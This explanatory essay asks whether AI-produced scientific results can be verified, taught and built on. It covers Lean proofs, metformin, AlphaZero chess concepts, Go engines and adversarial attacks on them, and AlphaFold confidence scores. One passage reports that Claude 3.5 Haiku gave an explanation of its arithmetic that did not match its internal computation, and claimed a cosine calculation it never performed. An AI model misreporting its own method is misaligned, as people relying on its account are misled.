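# Whether scientific knowledge produced by AI becomes usable by human institutions

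## What it takes for a machine's result to become usable knowledge

AI systems now predict the shapes of proteins, forecast the weather, propose new materials and prove mathematical conjectures. Often nobody, including the engineers who built the system, can follow how it reached a particular result. The result may still be correct, but other people have to check whether they can rely on it and then use it. Most of them do this in institutions such as journals, laboratories, public agencies and universities.

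The computational biologist Matthew Carter, in *The Legibility Problem* (2026), named the risk that scientific knowledge generated by AI "becomes incompatible with human understanding". AI systems might express their findings in concepts that do not correspond to human ones, or in formats that suit other AI systems better than human readers. They might also produce too many findings. Carter worries most that discoveries will go unused because no institution has the means to interpret or apply the mass of output that contains them. A discovery is of no use until people in laboratories, clinics or regulatory bodies turn it into a therapy, a material or a policy, and they have to understand it to do so. Carter adds that legibility is a matter of degree.

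Carter writes mostly about the future and argues mostly by analogy. His examples are chess engines whose moves grandmasters cannot fully explain, and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026, where some of the agents stopped using English. He concedes that Moltbook is much closer to slop than to science. He does not name an existing AI discovery that people have been unable to use, so how far the problem exists today, and in which fields, remains an open and largely empirical question.

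He also distinguishes the problem from mechanistic interpretability, the research field that tries to work out what happens inside AI models. His concern is with their outputs. If a model outputs two large numbers and their supposed product, anyone can check the result by multiplying, even if nobody understands the model. Conversely, programmers who wrote every line of a simulation may still be unable to retrace the billions of steps behind its output.

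### Why a neural network's route is hard to follow

Most of these systems are neural networks. The Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), a background article for lay readers, compares traditional software to a recipe. A programmer writes the steps and the computer carries them out. A neural network consists of nodes, which hold values, and connections between them, which vary in strength. It has no list of steps for its task. Instead, engineers feed it examples, and a training procedure adjusts the connection strengths until the outputs come close to what the engineers want. These adjusted numbers, called parameters, are what the network has "learned".

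An early neural network that the physicist John Hopfield published in 1982 had 30 nodes and 435 connections, with fewer than 500 parameters in all. A large language model today can have more than a trillion parameters. Its developers can read every one, but that doesn't help them much in understanding the model, because typically no single parameter represents a rule or a fact that a person would recognise. The model's computation is spread across a great many parameters at once.

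Researchers at Anthropic have traced a few such routes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network computes the approximate sum, another computes the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which did not match what they had seen inside the network. They guess that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, and learned to do sums separately. In another test, the model claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no evidence of any calculation.

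So a model's own account of its method is not a safe substitute for examining its internal computation. Even for a prompt of only tens of words, the researchers needed a few hours to understand what their method showed, and it captured only a fraction of the computation.

Philosophers call this condition epistemic opacity. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time exactly when the person does not know some epistemically relevant element of it at that time. The process is *essentially* opaque to that person exactly when the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all such elements. The relevant elements are roughly those that bear on whether the output deserves belief, and Humphreys lets them vary with the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, one reader may need a step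 that another finds too trivial to count. Humphreys had computer simulations in mind, but the definition fits neural networks unchanged. Because opacity is relative to a person and a time, a process can become less opaque as people study it. Opacity also applies to processes, not results, so everyone can understand the multiplication above even though the model that proposed it is opaque.

### Verifying, teaching and building on a result

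A result counts as usable knowledge when people outside the system that produced it can verify it, teach it and build on it. Verifying a result means establishing, independently of the system, that it is correct or how often results of its kind are correct. Teaching it means enabling others to explain why it holds, not just repeat it. Building on it means using it in further work, such as a new proof, a treatment or an engineering design. A result can meet each of these criteria to a different degree.

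Metformin, Carter's example, shows this without any AI. It is the standard first drug for type 2 diabetes. According to the review *Controversial effects of metformin on human physiology and pathophysiology*, chemists first synthesized it in 1922, doctors began to adopt it in the 1950s, and more than 150 million people now take it each year. Decades of use have established that it lowers blood sugar, and few drugs are better verified.

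Researchers still disagree about how metformin works. Sebo, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Metformin inhibits mitochondrial complex I in intestinal epithelium to promote glycaemic control*, describe how the explanation has changed. Before the 1990s, researchers thought that the drug mainly made tissues such as the gut use more glucose. Later work shifted attention to the liver, where metformin was thought to block complex I, an enzyme in the cell's energy-producing machinery. That account failed because the drug blocks the enzyme only at concentrations that patients on normal doses reach in the intestine. Sebo and colleagues now place the main action back in the gut. Another review, *From Current Therapeutics to Multitarget Ligands*, still gives the liver as the primary site and describes the precise mechanism as incompletely understood. A lecturer can therefore teach medical students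 the dose and side effects of metformin, but not an agreed explanation of why it works.

Doctors based other medical practices on metformin's effects before those effects were explained. For example, some cancer scans track a radioactive form of glucose, which tumours absorb in large amounts. Metformin makes the intestines absorb it too, which can hide a tumour. By the early 2010s, it was standard care for patients to stop taking metformin before such a scan, long before anyone could explain why the intestines absorbed the glucose. This approach has limits, and metformin's good record did not extend to its chemical relative phenformin. Evidence from Sebo and colleagues indicates that phenformin lowers blood sugar through the same mechanism, but it was taken off the market because it raised the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

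Carter also contrasts AI results with metformin, which came out of a long chain of human work, from herbal medicine through chemical purification and animal studies to clinical trials. People therefore knew a good deal about where the drug came from even when they did not understand its mechanism. An AI result may have no such history.

### Four ways of checking

The oldest way to check a mathematical or theoretical result is for a competent reader to go through the argument step by step, looking for mistakes. Someone who has followed the argument can usually explain it to others as well. But competent readers are scarce, and checking this way is slow. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics: no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians tend to rely on papers by people they know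 or in journals they trust. This makes it harder for unfamiliar authors to get their results accepted, and presumably harder for machines too.

A computer can check every step of a proof if someone writes the proof as code in software called a proof assistant. A proof written this way is called a formal proof. Ordinary proofs are written for human readers and leave out many tedious details. In a formal proof, according to Lean's official textbook, every step must rest on earlier definitions and theorems, and ultimately on basic axioms and rules. The software can fill in much of this detail for the author, but the complete proof must include it.

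Lean is the proof assistant that matters most for recent AI results. Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft Research in 2013. Here is a complete theorem in it, with its proof, adapted from Lean's introductory programming book:

```
theorem onePlusOneIsTwo : 1 + 1 = 2 :=
  rfl
```

The first line gives the theorem's name and, after the colon, its statement. The second line is the proof. `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself, which applies here because 1 + 1 computes to 2. If someone changes the 2 to a 15 and leaves the proof alone, Lean returns an error.

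Serious proofs run to thousands of lines, and people write them with the help of tactics, small programs that generate the detailed steps. Tactics can have bugs, but a separate component, the kernel, checks the finished steps and rejects faulty ones. The kernel does nothing else, so the part that people have to trust is small. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, it is small enough for outside developers to write their own version and check proofs independently.

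Several independent checkers have gone through the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, in a public trial, the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*. The file has 112 million lines, and the fastest checker takes 63 seconds. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) counts about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in the library (many of them generated automatically), from 770 contributors, with 60 people reviewing submissions. Formal proofs are quick to check, but writing them by hand has usually taken a lot of work. Rothgang's example is a project to formalize Carleson's theorem, a hard result about when a wave-like series adds up to the function it represents, which took 28 contributors and at least 35,000 lines of new code.

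Many of those 28 people were undergraduates or worked in other fields. They could help because Lean checked their work, so nobody had to vouch for them. This checking also lets later authors build on a formal theorem without reading its proof. Lean's kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable, and Lean's textbook says that once a proof is complete, "it doesn't matter what the proof is". But the proof matters a great deal to a mathematician who wants to know *why* the theorem is true. A formal check can make a result safe to build on while leaving it nearly impossible to teach. It also leaves open whether the statement in the code is the theorem people had in mind, a question that became pressing with the Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills results of 2026.

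Lean cannot check claims about the physical world, which need experiments. The metformin study, for example, tested whether the drug acts by blocking complex I in the gut. Sebo and colleagues bred mice whose intestinal lining made a yeast enzyme that can stand in for complex I and that metformin cannot block. If the hypothesis was right, these mice should not respond to the drug. Metformin drove the intestines of ordinary mice to take up glucose, but it did not do so in the altered mice. An experiment like this can check a hypothesis whether a person or a network proposed it. But it takes animals, equipment and time, and it covers only the conditions that the researchers tried, in this case male mice a few months old at most.

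Some results, such as a forecast of tomorrow's weather, come with no argument to read and cannot be tested by experiment in time. People can still build a track record by keeping the predictions, comparing them with what happened, and working out how large the errors were and whether a rival method would have done better. Chess players similarly trust their engines because the engines win. A track record gives a success rate over many cases but no reason for any particular result. It may also be a poor guide when a new case is out of distribution, meaning unlike the data on which the model was trained. Philosophers disagree about whether a good enough track record amounts to knowledge at all.

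### What institutions have to do with a result

Journals have to judge whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who has edited a journal, told the Simons Foundation that the proof assistant Lean settles only whether a paper is correct. His example was 17 plus 18 equals 35, which Lean will certify but no journal would print. If AI systems make correct papers plentiful, human editors and referees will still have to judge which are interesting.

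Laboratory researchers mostly want to know whether a result is worth their time. A model can list a thousand candidate materials for very little money, but someone then has to choose which to make. Researchers can tolerate a fair number of errors if they have some idea where the errors are likely to be and can catch them by experiment.

Forecasting agencies, such as national weather services, have less flexibility because they publish on a fixed schedule, other services plan around their forecasts, and they have to answer to the public when a warning fails. Standards bodies work more slowly and commit for longer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for instance, selects encryption methods that manufacturers then build into their products for years. It needs evidence that outside experts can challenge publicly, and a way to withdraw a method if a challenge succeeds. Drug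 regulators do not necessarily require an explanation of how a drug works. The US Food and Drug Administration approved metformin in December 1994, when its mechanism was unsettled.

Universities have to turn results into something students can learn, and software helps with part of this. Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's main developers, says that students usually wait perhaps a week for comments on an exercise sheet, while a proof assistant shows them immediately whether a proof works. If a machine produced the proof and no specialist has yet worked out the idea behind it, a student can still confirm that it is correct, but the lecturer may be unable to explain the idea.

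## Chess and Go engines: what players have learned from stronger machines

Chess and Go players faced the problem of learning from stronger machines before most scientists did. Chess engines, programs that play and analyse the game, have long been stronger than any person, and Go programs overtook the best professionals in 2016. Checking how strong an engine is is fairly easy, because every game ends in a result. Working out why its moves are good is harder, but players need to do it because they have to find their own moves in tournaments.

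### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi entirely by playing against itself. Carter notes that it learned chess in under four hours. The program combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe how this combination works in KataGo, a free Go program that learned in much the same way.

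For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program searches from the position on the board through moves and replies, favouring moves that the network rates as likely and moves that have led to good positions so far. When the search reaches a position it has not yet examined, the network estimates the chance of winning there, and the program updates its estimates for the moves that led to it. Programmers call each pass a visit. After hundreds or thousands of visits, the program plays the move that the search favours.

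The program uses these searches to play whole games against itself. Training then adjusts the network's move probabilities towards the search's choices, and its estimates of who will win towards the games' results. The improved network makes the next searches better, and the cycle repeats.

No step in this cycle explains why a move is good. A player who consults the engine gets a move, a numerical evaluation and the line of play that the engine expects. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) points out that the evaluation gives the preferred move but not the chess idea behind it. The expected line often doesn't help much either. According to *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025), the sequences that engines recommend are frequently too hard for most players to follow. An engine may correctly judge a position to be winning even though the win depends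 on a series of exact moves that the player is unlikely to find.

### Finding concepts inside the network

One way around this is to look for the reasons in the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from a position to its outputs. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) could predict many human chess concepts from these activations, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. The network might therefore also contain concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) set out to find some and teach them to grandmasters.

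They represent a concept as a vector *v*, a list of weights with one weight for each activation in a chosen layer of the network. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. To find a vector, they take AlphaZero's preferred line of play from some position and an inferior line that the search considered and rejected. They then look for weights that satisfy

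*v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)* for every step *t*,

where *z⁺* and *z⁻* are the activations along the preferred and the inferior line. In words, the concept should be at least as present in the line that AlphaZero chose as in the one it rejected. (For concepts that a good plan avoids, the inequality runs the other way.) Many vectors could satisfy such conditions, so the method favours those with few non-zero weights, on the view that a concept should contain nothing superfluous. They gathered their raw material from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Knowledge that appears only late in training is more likely to be advanced.

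This produced many candidate concepts, most of them useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues therefore checked whether a weaker network could learn each one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions exemplifying the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

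The researchers then checked whether the surviving concepts were new. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and measured how well each set of activations could reconstruct the concept's vector. They kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better, which removed a further 27.1%. About 17 of every thousand candidates passed both filters. However, the novelty test only compares samples of games as AlphaZero's own network represents them, so it cannot establish that no player ever had the idea.

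### Teaching four grandmasters

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, whom the earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), thanks by name. All the results are anonymous. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase:

- In phase 1, the players chose a move in each puzzle without help.
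- In phase 2, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines. They got no verbal explanation, and nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.
- In phase 3, they solved new puzzles that drew on the same concepts.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
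| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for that average, but their counts imply at least 0.3 if each concept counts once, so the gain is less certain than they report.

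The lack of a control group is a larger problem. Nobody solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between, or with a lesson on unrelated positions. Some of the improvement may have come from easier puzzles in phase 3, since the researchers split a small number of puzzles between phases at random. The players may also have learned only that the right answer in this study tends to look strange. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but answer that players at this level look for non-obvious moves anyway. The test on the weaker network did include a comparison with random positions, so the evidence that the concepts can be taught is better for the network than for the players. Schut and colleagues call the human result a proof of concept. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the study on AlphaZero, because DeepMind has published the puzzles but not the program or its games.

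One of the phase 1 puzzles illustrates what the players were learning. White has a bishop to bring into play, and the grandmaster put it on its natural square, e3, near the centre. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, further up the board, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. This gives Black a free pawn move, but the move weakens the shelter of Black's king. In one continuation, White can now give up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together, and come out better. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved. On seeing the line, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever as it provokes h6".

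This player solved none of the four puzzles for that concept in phase 1 and two of four in phase 3. Yet Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what the examples have in common. They describe the concept as, roughly, using tactical threats to improve one's own pieces and restrain the opponent's, which would fit a good deal of strong chess. So the player seems to have learned something from the examples that nobody can yet state as a principle. Chess trainers also teach with themed puzzles, but this way of learning may work only for people who are already very good. It didn't always work even for them. On another concept, which involved giving up material to gain space, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson and rejected the corresponding move after it.

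Researchers have since tried to put engine moves into words. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, reports that game-playing models can now justify their moves in English. However, *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* tested eight large language models and found that their explanations often rested on surface features of the position instead of ideas that carry over to other positions. The paper proposes a method for discovering reusable ideas automatically, and scores an explanation by how well its ideas separate good positions from bad ones. An explanation with a high score could be useful to a player even if it doesn't describe why the engine chose the move. Similarly, Claude said that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but it had used a different method.

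### Better moves in professional Go

Go provides a much larger sample, though not a controlled experiment. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and other superhuman programs followed in 2017. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021. It compared the chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's own choice. If KataGo's move gave a 60% chance and the professional's gave 57%, the decision scored 97 out of 100.

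Scores changed comparatively little for 66 years and then rose sharply. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, a novel move, one that departed from known sequences, scored on average 0.61 points lower than a familiar one. Afterwards, familiar moves scored 0.60 points higher than before and novel moves 1.11 points higher. Each point is one percentage point of winning chance on a single move, and a player makes about 30 moves in the part of the game that the study covers. By these figures, novel moves improved more than familiar ones but were still about 0.09 points worse on average, although Scientific American reported that they now contributed more to good decisions.

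Professionals might simply have memorised what the programs play. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before, and yet quality rose here too.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would be no use. These replies had improved as well.
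- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the historical record, so that moves copied from such games would be less likely to count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests make it unlikely that memorised sequences explain all of the improvement, but players may still be copying shapes and habits that engines favour without knowing why they work. The study also stops at move 60, because earlier work had found that players' learning from AI was mostly in the moves before that. In the forum discussion *How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, one participant argues that play after move 60 has not improved at all and that players are lost once their memorised material runs out. Another replies that the opening may just be where engines have produced the most ideas that people can grasp. An improvement mainly in the opening is consistent with both views.

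Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied professional games from 1980 to 2026, up to move 200. They treated each position as a network of stone groups and contested areas, and calculated how strongly the fate of each depends on the others. This measure, which they call strategic tension, is high when a single move can affect several parts of the board. Since 2016, professionals have kept tension higher than their predecessors did, close to the level of the engine Leela Zero. But the rise began around 2008, when Go programs were improving but still far from superhuman, so AlphaGo cannot be the whole explanation. In balanced positions, human error rates still climb through the late middlegame, while engines' rates seem to stay low, so the study doesn't show that professionals have mastered the more complicated positions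 they now take on.

Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train with KataGo every day and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches AI's choice more than 37% of the time. That figure does not by itself show that he is copying AI, because about 40% of all the professional moves in Shin and colleagues' data, which go back to 1950, matched KataGo's choice. Players' own accounts are more informative. *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (2026), an *MIT Technology Review* article excerpted on the forum TalkChess, reports that Lee Sedol complains of players who copy their moves "from an answer key", and that even top players do not understand all of AI's moves.

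### How people beat superhuman Go programs

Both studies of professional play use KataGo to evaluate play. It evaluates ordinary positions far better than any person, but Wang and colleagues found positions that it badly misjudges. They trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. It also won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

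The attack exploits a single mistake by KataGo. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large group in the shape of a ring, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, so a user who relied on it would have had almost no warning.

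Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the attack to beat several other leading programs. People learned this from a machine too, and it was much easier to pass on than AlphaZero's chess concepts. According to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), people can understand the attack, repeat it and easily tell novices how to defend against it.

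Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the flaw. KataGo's enormous winning record could not reveal the flaw because sensible players rarely build up the kind of position the attacker used. A professional reviewing a normal game still has good reason to trust KataGo, but its record is a poor guide to how it handles positions unlike those it trained on, whether or not an attacker has set them up. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a chess network that, playing without search, reaches a grandmaster-level rating of 2750 in ordinary chess but drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares.

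KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attack soon stopped working. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against this defence and against two of their own. One of these alternated nine rounds of attack and defence, and the other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer.

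| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | A different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
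| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained attacker won 81% of its games when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4% when the defender used 4,096. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, with differences that defeated the trained networks but hardly matter to a human defender. Because the weakness persisted when the network was changed, Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never meet an opponent that punishes its mistakes. They found it easy to block any particular attack once they knew about it, but this leaves developers repairing each losing pattern after someone has discovered it.

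## Protein structure prediction: an opaque model in everyday laboratory use

Biologists use AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as an everyday laboratory tool. They can work with a correct shape even if nobody can explain how the model arrived at it, and they can often test it by experiment. Two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

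### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in about 20 kinds. Biologists call each amino acid in the chain a residue. The chain folds, and its final shape largely determines which other molecules it can bind and so what it does in the body.

Biologists can read the order of a protein's residues from its gene quickly and cheaply. Finding the protein's shape by experiment takes months to years, according to Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. By then experimenters had worked out the structures of about 100,000 distinct proteins, while databases held billions of sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) notes that even for human proteins, decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the residues.

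One way to predict a shape is to simulate the physical forces on the chain, but this takes too much computation for even moderately large proteins. Another is to compare the sequences of related proteins in different species. These proteins usually have similar shapes although their sequences differ. Suppose residues 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes residue 12 bulkier, the protein may work badly until another mutation makes residue 80 smaller. The two positions will therefore tend to change together across many species, and a statistician can guess from the sequences alone that they touch.

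### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2, the version recognized with a Nobel Prize, first searches databases for sequences related to that of the target protein. It lines them up in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the protein chain. It also looks for known structures of similar proteins, though it can make a prediction without them.

The main part of the network, the Evoformer, works on this alignment and on a second table, which has an entry for every pair of residues and comes to represent how the two lie relative to each other. Each of the Evoformer's 48 blocks uses the alignment to revise the pair table and vice versa. Much of this relies on attention, an operation that calculates how much weight to give other entries when updating a particular one.

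The pair table has to describe a structure that can exist in three dimensions. If residue A is 5 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 Å apart. Jumper and colleagues therefore designed the network to update each pair partly from the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to.

A second part, the structure module, turns the tables into coordinates. It treats every residue as a separate rigid body, starts them all at the same point, and then moves and rotates them step by step. The chain can break during this process, which lets the module adjust one region without moving the rest. The module also sets the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the protein's backbone and distinguish one amino acid from another. The network then runs the result through the whole process again, for four passes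 in all.

Jumper and colleagues trained the network on experimental structures released by the end of April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Training adjusted the parameters to bring the predicted atoms closer to their measured positions. The team also hid parts of the alignments for the network to fill in, and added confident predictions from an earlier round of training as extra examples. The main training took about eleven days. The finished network takes about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a protein with 384 residues.

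The developers knew the network's design in full and had built some geometry and evolutionary biology into it, but nobody had written rules for how a chain folds. To see how a structure emerged, they trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks and extracted 192 intermediate structures per protein. For the protein LmrP, the network reached its final structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging the structure through nearly all of them. The intermediate structures show when the network reaches its final structure, but not why it predicts that one.

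### A blind test with public data

Since nobody can check a prediction by following the network's reasoning, the case for trusting AlphaFold rests on its track record. Structural biologists already had a good way to measure one, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has taken place every two years since 1994. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Experimenters who have determined a structure but not yet released it inform the organisers, who give the protein's sequence to the competing teams. Because the structure is not public, the teams cannot tune their models to it. They submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental structure.

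AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14 in 2020. Its median backbone error was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 Å. To calculate this error, one lays the predicted structure over the experimental one, measures the distance *d* between each backbone atom and its counterpart, and computes

*√((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)*.

This version of the measure excludes the worst-fitting 5% of residues, which are often experimental artefacts but sometimes real prediction errors. With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. The review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports summed contest scores of 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the runner-up.

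CASP14 had only 87 domains, parts of proteins that fold as units, so Jumper and colleagues also tested the network on 3,144 other chains. These had entered the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, after the cutoff for the training data and had no close match in that data. The median error was 1.46 Å. Both training and testing depended on experimenters having deposited their results in the archive for decades. By 2020 it held about 170,000 structures.

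A contest can only include proteins whose structures experimenters have determined, and those may be easier to predict than the rest. In *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction*, Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) caution that the successes are mainly for proteins with at least a distant relative among known structures. AlphaFold 2's accuracy also drops substantially when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. This is a milder case of KataGo's trouble with unfamiliar positions. AlphaFold often gives doubtful predictions low confidence scores, whereas KataGo kept estimating a high chance of winning until it had almost lost.

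### Reading the confidence scores

AlphaFold 2 estimates how accurate its prediction is at each residue and reports this as a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score predicts how closely the distances between a residue and its neighbours in the predicted structure would match those in an experimental one. *pLDDT*, part of an online course from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), divides the scores into bands. Above 90, both the backbone and the side chains are typically accurate. Between 70 and 90, the backbone is usually right but some side chains are not. Below 50, the region may have no fixed shape, or the network may have had too little information to predict it.

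Jumper and colleagues compared predicted and actual scores for 10,795 protein chains. On average, the actual score was 0.997 times the predicted score, minus 1.17, so a prediction of 90 corresponds to an actual score of about 88.6. The correlation was 0.76, so individual scores vary considerably around this average.

The pLDDT score covers only local structure. AlphaFold may predict two domains of a protein very well but arrange them unreliably. A second measure, predicted aligned error (PAE), covers their arrangement. EMBL-EBI's *PAE* defines this as the expected error, in ångströms, at residue X when the predicted and actual structures are aligned on residue Y. A low value for two residues in different domains indicates high confidence in the domains' relative positions.

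MDC1, a human protein that helps bring repair proteins to broken DNA, shows why users need both scores. *Karyopherin α-2 Mediates MDC1 Nuclear Import through a Functional Nuclear Localization Signal* describes a folded domain at one end of the protein, two more at the other, and a long series of repeats in between. The repeats contain no known structural motif, according to *MDC1 PST-repeat region promotes histone H2AX-independent chromatin association and DNA damage tolerance*. AlphaFold's predicted structure places the two ends close together, and a biologist might conclude that they touch.

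The user should first check pLDDT along the chain. A high score within an end domain supports the predicted shape of that domain, while a score below 50 in the middle would mean that the loops drawn there are not a reliable guide to the protein's shape. The user should then look up the PAE between one residue from each end. For MDC1, it shows that the predicted position of the ends relative to each other is essentially random. The user can still study each domain separately, but the picture gives no reason to design an experiment around contact between them.

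A high confidence score can also mislead. The protein 4E-BP2 has no fixed shape until it binds to a partner, but AlphaFold 2 predicts a helix with high confidence. The bound form was in its training data, and Jumper and colleagues explain that the network learns to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. Experimenters can determine and deposit a structure much more easily when a protein holds still. The high score is therefore justified for the structure an experiment would record, but not for the unbound protein in a cell.

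Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, convert AlphaFold's confidence scores for contacts between proteins into the probability that a predicted contact meets a given standard of accuracy. They compare past scores with how often the predictions met that standard, and fit a curve in which a higher score never gives a lower probability. The probabilities are easier to act on than the scores, but the network remains just as opaque.

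### How the predictions compare with experiment

The most useful outside check for laboratory users is *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023). In X-ray crystallography, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein, compute a map of where its electrons are, and fit a model of the atoms into the map. Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with 102 such maps, which they had computed without the original experimenters' deposited models. They also measured the predictions' errors against those models.

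To judge how large an error must be to matter, they measured how much a protein's structure varies even without prediction error. They compared 926 pairs of high-resolution structures, each pair showing one protein that had crystallized in two different ways. The last row of the table gives the differences within these pairs.

| Confidence (pLDDT) | Median error | Residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
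| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, two crystal forms | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The confidence scores separate good predictions from bad ones, but a tenth of the residues in the highest-confidence band are off by more than 2 Å, and the typical error in that band is twice the natural variation. Whether this matters depends on the work. A biologist comparing distantly related proteins, whose structures may differ by 2 or 3 Å, can tolerate an error of 1 Å, but a chemist fitting a drug into a binding pocket may not be able to.

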